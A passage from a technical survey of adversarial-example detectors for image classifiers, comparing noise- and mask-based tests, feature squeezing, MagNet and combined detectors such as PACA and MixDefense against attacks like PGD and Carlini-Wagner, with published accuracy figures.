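Two detectors from 2025 keep the idea of a small alteration but change what the detector alters or compares. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, cover part of the image with a small dark square and slide it from the top left to the bottom right. At each of $n$ positions, the classifier gives a probability $p_{ij}$ to each class $j$. The score is the average entropy, a measure of how undecided the classifier is:

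$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}.$$

An output of 99% for one class and 1% for another has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while 90% and 10% give 0.47. The detector, SWM-AED, flags an image whose score exceeds a threshold, by default 0.1. It does not compare this score with the entropy for the uncovered image, so a clean photograph that the classifier labels with low confidence gets a high score even if the mask makes no difference. Subtracting the entropy for the uncovered image might help.

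On CIFAR-10, with a classifier of 96% accuracy and a mask of 7 by 7 pixels, detection accuracy was 96.0% for JSMA, 90.0% for DeepFool, 85.5% for FGSM, 76.0% for PGD and 62.5% for BIM, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are optimistic because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do. With a classifier of 80.8% accuracy, detection accuracy fell to 73.5% for DeepFool and 65.0% for FGSM, which is consistent with what Zhao and colleagues found with weak classifiers. For DeepFool, the mask detector does no better than the noise tests of 2019, and it has to run the classifier once for every mask position.

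Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, also use random noise, but they measure its effect inside the network. Their detector records the outputs of selected neurons before and after adding a small random perturbation to the input. The change between the two recordings is the neuron coverage change rate (NCCR). Pu and colleagues first reduced this change to a single distance, which was larger on average for adversarial images, but the distances for clean and adversarial images overlapped. They therefore give the changes of the individual neurons to a small network with 1,792 parameters, which learns from clean and adversarial examples to tell them apart, replacing a hand-set threshold.

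The table compares NCCR, trained on PGD alone, with the attack-cost detector of Zhao and colleagues. The figures are areas under the ROC curve on ImageNet.

| Attack | NCCR | Attack as Defense |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| PGD | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| DeepFool | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| JSMA | 0.922 | 0.996 |

The two detectors perform almost equally well except on JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels. Pu and colleagues suggest that noise spread over the whole image is poorly suited to detecting such a perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with an older network, NCCR was clearly ahead, scoring 0.999 against 0.918 on Carlini-Wagner. In principle, it also needs much less computation because it doesn't run a second attack. However, it must train on adversarial examples, as most feature-based statistical detectors do. It is in effect a hybrid that uses a minor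 alteration to produce features and then analyses them statistically.

### From detection to correction

If a small push can send an adversarial image back across the boundary, it may also reveal the original label. A driverless car that detects a tampered stop sign still has to recognize it as a stop sign. In the log-odds test, the class that gains most when noise is added is a natural guess for the original label. Roth and colleagues trained a second classifier on these gains and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD from 2.6% to 92.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 96%.

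*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses a second attack to correct the label of an image that a detector has already flagged. The method moves the image in whatever direction lowers the classifier's confidence in its current answer until the answer changes, then takes the new answer as the corrected label. It needs no training or threshold because it assumes that every input it receives is adversarial.

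The table shows CIFAR-10 results with DeepFool as the second attack and 1,000 images per row. The LocalSearch attack changes a few pixels drastically, using only the classifier's output probabilities.

| First attack | Norm of first attack | Norm of second attack | Correct label recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.139 | 0.0032 | 99.1% |
| BIM | 0.270 | 0.0005 | 99.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.0030 | 99.9% |
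| Carlini-Wagner | 0.157 | 0.0003 | 99.8% |
| LocalSearch | 5.756 | 0.0194 | 91.3% |

These norms are the most direct measurement of how close such images are to the boundary. For Carlini-Wagner, the second attack's perturbation was about 500 times shorter than the first's and pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.978 to the reversed first perturbation (1 would be a perfect match). The earlier example favored the attacker by assuming a margin of 0.01. With a margin of 0.0003, the flat-boundary model gives a single noise draw an almost 50% chance of crossing the boundary, the highest the model allows.

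In *Nowhere to Hide*, LocalSearch left a perturbation as strong as the FGSM perturbations, but its images still lay only 0.02 from the decision boundary. A strong perturbation therefore doesn't guarantee that an image lies far from the boundary. A minor-alteration test depends on where the attack stopped, and these attacks, run with Foolbox's default settings, apparently stopped soon after they succeeded.

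Correction is harder than detection. Any change of label is enough for detection, but the nearest boundary may lead to a third class instead of the right one. When the first attack targeted the class that the classifier had ranked fifth, the method recovered the right label for about 85% of Carlini-Wagner images but only 12% of FGSM images, whose average norm had grown to 9.2. Correction also makes the detector's mistakes worse. If the detector flags a clean image that the classifier had labelled correctly, the second attack continues until the label changes, so the corrected label is certain to be wrong.

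## When do small-change tests fail?

Minor-alteration tests work best on images that lie just past a decision boundary, but PGD and Carlini-Wagner with a large $\kappa$ push images further. Under the margin formula, noise is no more likely to change the label of an adversarial image 0.2 past the boundary than that of a clean image with a margin of 0.2. An adversarial image further past the boundary is more stable than that clean image. Pu and colleagues' 2025 statement that adversarial examples are "always less robust" fairly describes those produced by minimum-distance attacks, but not adversarial examples in general.

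### Deep in the wrong class

For their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested feature squeezing against many attacks on CIFAR-10. This method compares the classifier's output before and after simplifying the image. They reduced the colours to 5 bits, applied a 2-by-2-pixel median filter, and smoothed with non-local means. They used the same threshold for every attack, and it flagged 5.07% of clean images.

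| Attack | Limit on the perturbation | Detection rate, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | $L_2$ norm of 0.25 | 73.6 |
| PGD | $L_2$ norm of 0.5 | 45.4 |
| PGD | 8 grey levels per value | 8.2 |
| PGD | 16 grey levels per value | 0.2 |
| BIM | 8 grey levels per value | 8.7 |
| BIM | 16 grey levels per value | 0.3 |
| FGSM | 8 grey levels per value | 29.3 |
| FGSM | 16 grey levels per value | 35.3 |
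| FGSM | 32 grey levels per value | 32.8 |

At a limit of 16 levels, the detector flagged PGD images about 25 times less often than clean ones. Lowering the threshold would probably have added false alarms much faster than detections.

The FGSM rows show that perturbation energy does not explain why the test fails. With a limit of 16 levels, FGSM uses at least as much energy as PGD, up to about 12 on a CIFAR-10 image, yet the detector caught 35.3% of FGSM's images and almost none of PGD's. FGSM's single step often leaves an image not far past the decision boundary, while PGD's many steps move it farther.

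DeepFool looks like an exception, because the attack normally stops at the decision boundary, yet feature squeezing caught only 39.2% of its images. A likely reason is that many of these images had been changed far more than expected from DeepFool. In the review's test, MagNet caught 57.3% of the DeepFool images, although it missed nearly all images with faint perturbations.

An attacker can also push an image further into the wrong class by raising $\kappa$, the confidence the attack requires. Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Detection Bayesian Game*, attacked ImageNet photographs with $\kappa$ between 0 and 20, then tested the resulting images by adding noise, denoising, and comparing labels. Each increase in $\kappa$ made the Carlini-Wagner images harder to detect. The same happened with stAdv, which moves pixels instead of changing their values, so the effect does not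 depend on how the perturbation looks.

### Stronger alterations and their price

A stronger alteration is the natural remedy, but it also has to leave clean images' labels unchanged. In the margin model, noise whose standard deviation equals an image's distance from the boundary flips the image's label in 16% of single draws. For adversarial images at different depths, the table shows how the noise needed to reach that rate affects clean images with a margin of 0.2.

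| Depth of the adversarial image | Noise needed | Clean images that change label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 31% |

At a depth of 0.2 the test is no better than guessing, and at greater depths it flags clean images more often than adversarial ones. This happens at every noise level, because the noise moves both kinds of image by the same amount.

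Repeating a weaker alteration helps up to a point. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) repeatedly alters an image's frequency components and stops when the evidence passes an upper or a lower threshold. Images near the boundary need few alterations, and images further away need more. In the margin model, noise of 0.05 flips an image at a depth of 0.1 in only 2.3% of draws, but thirty draws detect it about half the time and flag a clean image with a margin of 0.2 in 0.1% of cases. At a depth of 0.2, extra draws don't help, because they flag the clean image just as often.

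Denoising doesn't remove this drawback either. Deng, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting C&W Adversarial Images Based on Noise Addition-Then-Denoising*, used it to protect clean images from the strong noise needed to detect high-confidence attacks. But as Zeng and colleagues point out, the test's false alarm rate rises with the standard deviation of the noise, because even a clean image loses its label when the noise is strong enough. A denoiser can smooth what is left of the picture, but it can only estimate the detail that the noise has hidden. It also moves images only a limited distance towards natural ones, so the denoiser in the earlier example, which exposed 98% of images at a depth of 0.01, would expose practically none at 0.2.

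A single noise level also has to work for images with very different margins. Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, give the example of a football photograph that an attack caused the model to label "golf". The adversarial version's label changed at a noise intensity of 0.1, while the clean version's label didn't change until about 2.4, so any level in between would have distinguished them. They then measured this gap for 3,000 images and four attacks. With Gaussian noise, no level worked for some pairs because the clean image's label changed first.

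Their detector, Falcon, therefore chooses the noise for each image. A network trained on clean images compresses the input and rebuilds it, and the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, called the residual, becomes the noise pattern. The pattern is strongest in fine detail, where much of a perturbation sits, and mostly spares the parts that matter for the right label. A second network sets the intensity $\sigma$ by minimising

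$$\frac{1}{\sigma} + 0.1\,\|x_n - x\|,$$

where $x_n$ is the image with the noise added. The first term favours strong noise and the second penalises it for changing the image. At a false alarm rate of 5%, Falcon caught 92.9% of PGD images and 91.2% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10, and 93.1% and 94.0% on ImageNet.

These are good results, but Falcon only partly resolves the dilemma. For a given pattern, the intensity that minimises the sum depends only on the size of the residual, which contains no information about how far the image lies from a boundary. An image far from a boundary therefore doesn't get stronger noise for that reason. Shen and colleagues also assume that attacks keep the perturbation small and usually end near the boundary.

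Handwritten digits are the one clear exception, because rounding them to black and white removes even a change of 80 grey levels and leaves the digit intact. It therefore hardly matters how far the attack pushed the image into the wrong class. On MNIST, Aldahdooh and colleagues found that feature squeezing caught 95.2% of PGD images with a limit of 64 levels and 89.7% of BIM images with a limit of 80. Photographs can't be rounded this drastically without harming the image.

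### Published results that conflict

The evidence so far suggests that minor-alteration tests catch faint perturbations and miss strong ones, but only one of two comparisons from 2021 and 2022 supports this. Liu and colleagues found that feature squeezing caught under 9% of PGD and BIM images and 68.3% of one set of Carlini-Wagner images. Chen and colleagues found the reverse, with feature squeezing scoring 95.55% on PGD and only 55.47% on Carlini-Wagner.

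Shen and colleagues also tested feature squeezing as a baseline for their own detector, as did Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. All figures in the table are percentages. Those from Chen and colleagues are accuracies, and the rest are detection rates at a false alarm rate of about 5%.

| Study | Images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8.2 | 68.3 |
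| Shen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 46.0 | 5.6 |
| Shen and colleagues | ImageNet | 59.8 | 65.4 |
| Yu and colleagues, limit 0.03 | ImageNet | 66.9 | 30.4 |
| Yu and colleagues, limit 0.1 | ImageNet | 57.2 | 1.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet | 95.6 | 55.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Caltech-256 | 100 | 58.3 |

The size of the PGD perturbation does not explain any of the conflict between Liu and Chen, because the limits were nearly the same. Chen and colleagues used a limit of 0.03, or 7.65 grey levels, and the limit in the CIFAR-10 test was 8 grey levels.

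The difference in measures doesn't explain the reversed order either. Chen and colleagues don't define "detection accuracy", but it is presumably the share of correct decisions on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. On that scale, the CIFAR-10 results become 52% for PGD and 82% for Carlini-Wagner, so the order stays reversed. The threshold may have mattered more. An accuracy of 100% on Caltech-256 means the detector flagged no clean image. If the same threshold applied to Carlini-Wagner, an accuracy of 58.3% corresponds to a detection rate of about 17%. A lower threshold would then have caught more of those images but also raised some false alarms.

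Attacks labelled "Carlini-Wagner" differ even more between papers. Liu and colleagues' figures match those in the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues to the second decimal and evidently come from there. The review describes the attack as a high-confidence version, and the detection rate fell from 68.3% at a setting of 8 to 44.3% at 16. Chen and colleagues used $\kappa = 1$, which leaves an image barely past the boundary. Yu and colleagues used Carlini-Wagner's loss inside a fixed limit, so their version continued after an image crossed the boundary. They report that it took images much further past the boundary than PGD did, and feature squeezing caught almost none of them at a limit of 0.1.

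That doesn't explain the low score for $\kappa = 1$, where a minor alteration should work best. This may be because feature squeezing scores an image by the total change in its class probabilities, and the wrong class has less probability to lose when the image is near the boundary. With $\kappa = 1$ and two plausible classes, the wrong class has a probability of at most 73%. Even if the alteration moves all of that to the original class, the score reaches only 1.46, whereas a PGD image with 100% confidence can reach 2. Yu and colleagues noticed the same effect and limited the confidence their own attack produced, because very high confidence made its images easier to detect. Greater confidence thus makes an image's label less likely to change, but makes the change in probabilities larger if it does.

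Even when PGD has pushed a large photograph far into the wrong class, altering the image can still change the classifier's output, because the alteration can be much stronger than the perturbation. The ImageNet classifier of Yu and colleagues tolerated Gaussian noise of 0.1, which has a norm of about 39 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, while a perturbation with a limit of 0.03 has a norm of at most 11.6. Their CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated noise of only 0.01, with a norm of about 0.55, while PGD with a limit of 8 levels can reach 1.74. The margin model would have allowed noise of 0.05 there, so it overestimates how much noise this network tolerates. Smoothing also damages small images more. A median filter that barely affects a large photograph can erase a cat's eye in a CIFAR-10 image, which forces the defender to set a higher threshold.

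This explains only part of the gap. Shen and colleagues ran feature squeezing on both image collections, and each time the two attacks ranked in the opposite order from the earlier comparison. The studies used different classifiers, squeezing strengths and attack details, and the published results aren't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

The simple rule holds in a narrower form. With one classifier, one detector and one multi-step attack, detection falls as the attack gets stronger. Across studies, the result depends on how far past the boundary the image lies, compared with the strongest alteration that clean images can withstand, and on how easily that alteration disrupts the perturbation. The attack's name and perturbation energy don't predict the result. The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues caught nearly all PGD images even though they lay slightly further from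 the boundary than clean ones, which shows how much the perturbation's fragility can matter.

### Treating stability as suspicious

If an attack makes an image more stable than a photograph should be, a defender can check for that excess stability. Yu and colleagues' detector requires an input to have two seemingly contradictory properties of clean images: random noise rarely changes their label, yet a deliberate attack can change it in only a few steps.

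The noise criterion adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ and measures the change in the class probabilities $F$:

$$\Delta = \|F(x) - F(x+\eta)\|_1.$$

A large $\Delta$ is suspicious, as in any minor-alteration test. The boundary criterion runs PGD on the input twice, once towards a randomly chosen class and once towards any other class, and counts the steps each run takes to change the label. The detector rejects the input if $\Delta$ or either count exceeds its threshold.

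Zhao and colleagues also attack the input again and count the steps, but they flag low counts. The two detectors are compatible because clean images have counts in between. A low count indicates an adversarial image just past the decision boundary, which the noise criterion of Yu and colleagues would catch, while a high count indicates one too far past it.

The combined detector caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of Carlini-Wagner images on ImageNet when the attacker was unaware of the detector, the false alarm rate was 5%, and the perturbation limit was 0.03. When the limit was 0.1, about 25 grey levels, it caught 89.6% and 57.0%, still far more than feature squeezing did.

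The two criteria matter most when the attacker tries to make $\Delta$ small. In a run of 400 steps, the $\Delta$ values of adversarial images began to overlap with those of clean ones after about 100 steps. From roughly the same point, the adversarial images needed more steps than clean ones to reach another class. The attack's step size affected which criterion worked better. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the noise criterion caught 58.5% of PGD images made with small steps and 6.6% of those made with large steps, while counting the steps to a random class caught 20.5% and 72.4%, respectively. The whole detector always caught at least 49% on ImageNet, where feature squeezing caught at most 0.3%. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the whole detector's worst result was 26.4%.

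Few services could accept a false alarm rate of 20%, or even 10%. The detector is also slow, taking about five seconds to check a clean ImageNet photograph, nearly all of it spent on the attack towards any other class. On CIFAR-10, that attack could not distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, because the classifier was so confident about clean images that they too needed very many steps to change class. Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector where clean images are fragile under noise or far from the boundary, and they found both problems on CIFAR-10. In 2020, other researchers defeated the detector with an attack that satisfied both of its criteria for clean images.

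## How are the two kinds of detector combined?

A statistical detector misses faint perturbations, while a minor-alteration detector misses images that lie deep in the wrong class, and moving an image that far usually takes a stronger perturbation. Since the two kinds mostly fail on different images, running both should catch more attacks than either alone. Researchers have combined them since 2017, and the combinations differ mainly in how they turn two measurements into one decision.

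### MagNet

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) divide adversarial examples by their distance from clean data. They assume that clean images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. An adversarial input may lie far from this surface. A digit classifier with no option to decline, for example, must name a digit even when the picture contains none. An adversarial input may also lie close to the surface, where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet tries to reject the distant inputs and correct the near ones.

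Both tasks rely on autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and rebuild it. MagNet's autoencoders learn only from clean images, so they should rebuild clean images well and others badly. One kind of detector measures the reconstruction error,

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p,$$

where $ae(x)$ is the rebuilt image and $p$ is 1 or 2. It flags the input if the error exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets on clean images. This is a statistical detector, and a faint perturbation adds too little to the error for it to notice.

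MagNet therefore has another kind of detector, which runs the classifier on both $x$ and $ae(x)$ and compares the two sets of class probabilities, $P$ and $Q$. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i},$$

where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. That makes it a minor-alteration detector, with the autoencoder supplying the alteration.

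When a classifier is very confident, rebuilding an image can change the logits a lot but the probabilities very little. Suppose the top logit leads the next by 20 before rebuilding and by 10 afterwards. The probability of the top class stays above 99.99%, so the divergence is almost zero. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a "temperature" $T$ before computing the probabilities. With $T = 10$, the probability falls from 88% to 73%, which is easy to measure. They found that low temperatures work better on adversarial images classified with low confidence and high temperatures on those classified with high confidence, so they used both.

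MagNet flags an input if any of its detectors does. Otherwise, an autoencoder called the reformer rebuilds the input, and the classifier labels the rebuilt version. The reformer should remove a faint perturbation that the detectors missed.

On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen used one reconstruction-error detector with a false alarm rate of 0.5% and two divergence detectors (temperatures 10 and 40) with rates of 1% each. Together they should flag at most 2.5% of clean images. But accuracy on clean images fell by 3.8 points, from 90.6% to 86.8%, so the reformer probably also changed some correct labels.

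MagNet reportedly either flagged or correctly labelled 99.9% of images attacked with FGSM at a limit of 0.025, 93.7% of those attacked with Carlini-Wagner and 93.4% of those attacked with DeepFool. The lowest figure was 76.3%, for an iterative attack with an $L_2$ limit of 0.25. These figures include images on which the attack failed, such as the 46% of the FGSM images that the undefended classifier labelled correctly.

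Meng and Chen also raised Carlini-Wagner's confidence parameter $\kappa$ from 0 to 100. As $\kappa$ grew, the reformer corrected fewer images and the detectors caught more. MagNet did worse at intermediate values, where the reformer was already failing and the detectors were not yet reliable. Meng and Chen call this a "window of opportunity" for the attacker. Against an attacker who did not know about it, MagNet flagged or corrected more than 80% of images at every setting.

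Later tests gave much lower figures. Meng and Chen report complete success against FGSM at a limit of about 13 grey levels, but at a limit of 16, the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues reports the 3% detection rate mentioned earlier. The review counts only flagged images, not corrected labels, which explains part of the gap. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the reformer is suited to faint perturbations and these were strong. Differences between the autoencoders or their thresholds may also contribute.

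According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet was also less effective against EAD, the attack that leaves many pixel values unchanged, than against $L_2$ attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the attacker was unaware of the defence. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes MagNet as two stages in series, in which the reformer has to repair whatever the detectors miss. A perturbation too small for the detectors to catch but too concentrated for the reformer to smooth away would get past both, and EAD may produce such perturbations.

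### Pairing SPAM with a noise test

A 2019 framework pairs the two kinds of detector more directly. Its statistical detector uses SPAM features and an ensemble classifier to find large perturbations. Its other detector is the simple Gaussian noise test, with a threshold on the change in the image classifier's output. The experiments used ImageNet and six attacks: FGSM, randomised FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, untargeted Carlini-Wagner, and targeted Carlini-Wagner.

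*Complete Defense Framework to Protect Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical detector for noticeable perturbations and a minor alteration detector for unnoticeable ones. Instead of rejecting flagged images, the framework removes the perturbation with a network called ResGN and sends the cleaned images to a classifier to be labelled. Images that neither detector flags go straight to the same classifier. The classifier is adversarially trained, which means that it learned from attacked images with their correct labels.

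The cleaning network comes from *Cleaning Adversarial Perturbations Via Residual Generative Network For Face Verification*, an earlier paper by Su, Sun and colleagues. Its training uses two existing face-recognition networks and minimises the sum of a pixel loss, a texture loss and a verification loss. Presumably the pixel and texture losses keep the cleaned picture close to the original, and the verification loss keeps the face recognisable as the same person.

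This design makes a detector's mistakes less harmful. Suppose the detectors flag 5 of every 100 clean images. If the system rejects them, five users get no answer. If it cleans them and the classifier labels 80% of the cleaned images correctly, only one user gets a wrong answer. If both detectors miss an adversarial image, it still goes to a classifier that is harder to fool.

However, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, whether or not a detector flags them. *MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) found that one well-known version reduced this accuracy by 7.2% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on MNIST.

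Sun and colleagues report that the framework withstood FGSM, randomised FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and universal perturbations in tests on ImageNet. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier when added to many images.

### Flagging an input if either test fires

The simplest way to combine two detectors is to flag an input if either detector flags it. The two-step test follows this rule, since an input must pass both a minor-alteration test and a statistical test.

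If the two tests err independently and flag shares $a$ and $b$ of some group of images, then together they flag

$$1 - (1-a)(1-b).$$

For two tests that each have a false alarm rate of 2.5%, this gives $1 - 0.975^2$, or about 4.9%. The next table applies the formula to adversarial images. The rates for the single tests are invented, but they follow the pattern of the published results.

| Perturbation | Statistical test | Minor-alteration test | Either test |
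|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Faint | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The combination works well on the smallest and largest perturbations and worst on those in between, where neither test is reliable. MagNet's performance dips for the same reason.

Real tests are seldom independent. The combined false alarm rate is 2.5% if both tests flag the same clean images, perhaps because noisy photographs trigger both, and 5% if they never flag the same one. The detection rate in the middle depends far more on the overlap, ranging from 40% if both tests catch the same adversarial images to 80% if they catch entirely different ones. A defender therefore wants two tests that raise false alarms on the same clean images but catch different attacks.

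Combining tests slightly lowers detection of the perturbations that a single test suits best, a loss the table does not show, but greatly raises detection of the others. A defender who can accept 5% false alarms could instead allot all of them to one test and lower its threshold accordingly. If a test's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for clean and adversarial images, but a higher average for the adversarial ones, the statistical test alone would catch 98% of strong perturbations but only 17% of faint ones. The minor-alteration test alone would catch 91% of faint perturbations but only 9% of strong ones. The 98% and 91% figures are slightly better than those of the combination.

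The defender doesn't have to divide the allowed false alarms equally between the two tests. If strong perturbations are very easy to recognise, the defender can set the statistical test's threshold so high that almost no clean image exceeds it, which leaves nearly all the allowed false alarms for the minor-alteration test.

### Checking the image against its label

Yang and colleagues divide the allowance unequally in this way. MixDefense has one layer for large perturbations, which examines the image before it reaches the classifier, and one for small perturbations, which examines the image together with the classifier's output.

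The layer for large perturbations measures noise in the colours. For each pixel, it subtracts the average of the red, green and blue values from each of the three and combines the results:

$$s = \left(\sum_{c=1}^{3}(x_c - \bar{x})^8\right)^{1/8}.$$

Because the exponent is high, $s$ depends mostly on the largest deviation. A nearly grey pixel with the values 100, 102 and 98 has $s = 2.2$. If an attack changes the values by +8, −8 and +8, $s$ rises to 8.7. A steganalysis-style filter then compares each pixel's $s$ with those of its neighbours, which removes more of the picture's content. Changing all three colour values of a pixel by the same amount would leave $s$ unchanged, so this layer should miss a perturbation that alters only brightness.

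In a clean image, the filtered values cluster around zero, so a histogram of them has a tall, narrow peak. A perturbation spreads them out and flattens the histogram. The layer's score is the variance of the bar heights. If 100 pixels fall into five bars of height 0, 10, 80, 10 and 0, the variance is 920. If a perturbation spreads them to 10, 25, 30, 25 and 10, the variance falls to 70. Yang and colleagues set the threshold with clean images and images that contain random noise, so they need no adversarial examples for this layer.

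They report an accuracy of at least 97% when the attack can change each value by more than about 0.07, or 18 grey levels. For attacks with an $L_2$ limit, the layer reached that accuracy only at a norm of about 7. Its accuracy fell quickly below these strengths.

The other layer, ContraNet, checks whether the image fits the classifier's label, whereas a minor-alteration test checks whether the label changes when the image is altered slightly. An encoder compresses the image to a short list of numbers, and a generator builds a new image from that list and the classifier's label. If the label is right, the new image resembles the input. If an attack has made the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the generator draws a speed limit sign, which clearly differs from the input.

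Another network, $M$, learns to measure that difference. For each clean image $x$, its training uses a version $x^+$ that the generator built with the correct label and a version $x^-$ that it built with a wrong one. Training minimises

$$\max\left(d(M(x), M(x^+)) - d(M(x), M(x^-)) + m,\ 0\right),$$

where $d$ is a distance. This loss reaches zero when the wrong version is further from the original than the correct version by at least a margin $m$.

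ContraNet's accuracy was at least 85% against small perturbations with a limit on each value, and averaged above 90% for $L_2$ norms between 0.5 and 7. This stability makes sense, because a stop sign still looks like a stop sign even when an attack has pushed it far into the "speed limit" class. ContraNet should therefore cover part of the middle range, where minor-alteration tests begin to fail. It failed mostly on images that people also found hard to recognise. In some, the perturbation had changed a key feature so much that the image resembled the wrong class.

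The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues used a single threshold against every attack, which is a fairer test than tuning the threshold to each attack. With the full system, accuracy on clean images was 98.2% on MNIST, 96.8% on GTSRB and 90.3% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 accuracy is four percentage points lower than the undefended classifier's, although they describe the results as on par.

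ContraNet also needs a generator that can draw a convincing picture of every class, and the classes have to look distinct. Yang and colleagues expect it to do worse on ImageNet, where many photographs fit several labels and some are mislabeled. They suggest adding layers, which could be existing detectors, to handle medium perturbations. Under the either-test rule, each new layer would bring its own false alarms.

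### Adding two scores

PACA, a detector by Chen and colleagues, adds the scores of two neural networks before making any decision. The networks have identical designs, but one examines the image and the other examines a map of the classifier's gradients.

The gradient map relies on a regularity seen in 500 clean images and their adversarial versions. For DDN and EAD images, whose perturbations are faint, the classifier's top logit is only slightly higher than the next, while for PGD images it is much higher. The classifier's confidence therefore tends to show signs of an attack that is hard to see in the pixels.

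To compute the map, PACA takes the loss that the classifier would have if its own answer were correct, $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen class. It then works out how strongly $L$ depends on each pixel value. With only two classes, the result is

$$\nabla_x L = (1-p)\,\nabla_x\left(Z_{\text{other}} - Z_{\text{chosen}}\right).$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.4 for an image classified with 60% confidence and 0.0003, more than a thousand times smaller, for one classified with 99.97% confidence. The map therefore reflects both how confident the classifier is and which pixels its prediction depends on.

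Measuring the gradient of the loss is closely related to adding noise. If a detector adds very weak noise with standard deviation $s$ to every value, the loss $L$ typically changes by about $s\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2$. The gradient measures the same sensitivity without altering the image, so it gives the effect of an infinitely small alteration in any direction.

Both networks use design features from neural steganalysis. Like SRNet, they avoid average pooling in their early layers. Shortcut connections carry the weak signal past intermediate layers so it does not fade.

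The table shows PACA's accuracy against unaware attackers, in per cent.

| Attack | ImageNet | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| SF | 98.30 | 97.19 |
| EAD | 89.22 | 90.71 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.05 | 97.97 |
| DDN | 91.47 | 97.29 |
| PGD | 99.32 | 99.32 |

PACA was more accurate than all four single detectors in the comparison on every minimum-distance attack. On DDN with ImageNet, it led the best of them by almost 22 percentage points. On PGD, SRM was slightly better than PACA on both image collections. EAD was the hardest attack for PACA. Chen and colleagues explain that both traces are weak because EAD's perturbations are slight and its confidence is not especially low.

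They also removed parts of PACA to see what each contributes. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Version | DDN | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Full PACA | 91.47 | 96.05 |
| Gradient map only | 91.07 | 68.47 |
| Image only | 76.19 | 92.16 |
| No shortcut connections | 89.04 | 66.35 |
| Logits only, with a simple network | 75.75 | 60.61 |

The gradient map detects most DDN images, as expected for a faint attack. Carlini-Wagner is also faint, but PACA detects it mainly from the image. The confidence setting is a likely reason. With $\kappa = 1$, the wrong class leads by about one logit, which is ordinary for a clean photograph that is hard to classify, whereas few clean photographs have a lead near zero. Unrounded pixel values may also have helped PACA detect Carlini-Wagner from the image, as they may have helped SRM.

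Removing the shortcut connections lowers accuracy on Carlini-Wagner to about the level of the gradient map alone. This suggests that the pixel trace exists but is so weak that an ordinary deep network loses it. The low scores for logits alone show that the gradient map contains information beyond the classifier's confidence.

Averaged over the two attacks, the detector is 84% accurate with the image alone, 80% with the gradient map alone, and 94% with both. Against each attack separately, using both is only 0.4 to 4 percentage points more accurate than using whichever input works better for that attack. Most of the benefit of combining them is that the defender does not need to know which input to use.

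Adding the two tests' scores gives different detection rates from flagging an input if either test fires. The next table shows these rates for the earlier bell-curve example, using two independent tests with the same strengths as before and a total false alarm rate of about 5%.

| Perturbation | Either test fires | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| In between | 0.64 | 0.78 |
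| Faint | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Adding the scores helps in the middle, where two moderately high scores can together exceed the threshold. At the ends, the uninformative test adds only random variation, which makes the sum less reliable than the informative test alone. PACA's networks can reduce this loss by learning to give scores near zero when they detect nothing, so the example overstates the disadvantage for a trained system.

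PACA needs adversarial examples for training, but it depends less on the choice of attack than SRM does. Versions trained on SF or EAD detected the other attacks well on both image datasets, and those trained on DDN or Carlini-Wagner also transferred.

### Looking for outliers

Liu and colleagues train their detector, AEAE, without adversarial examples. It uses one small autoencoder to compute the same two measurements as MagNet, then applies an outlier test to them to detect adversarial images. The measurements are the reconstruction error and the prediction distance, which is how much the classifier's output changes when the image is replaced by its reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, the prediction distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two outputs. On ImageNet, it is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, because Liu and colleagues found that the divergence was not distinctive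 enough with 1,000 classes.

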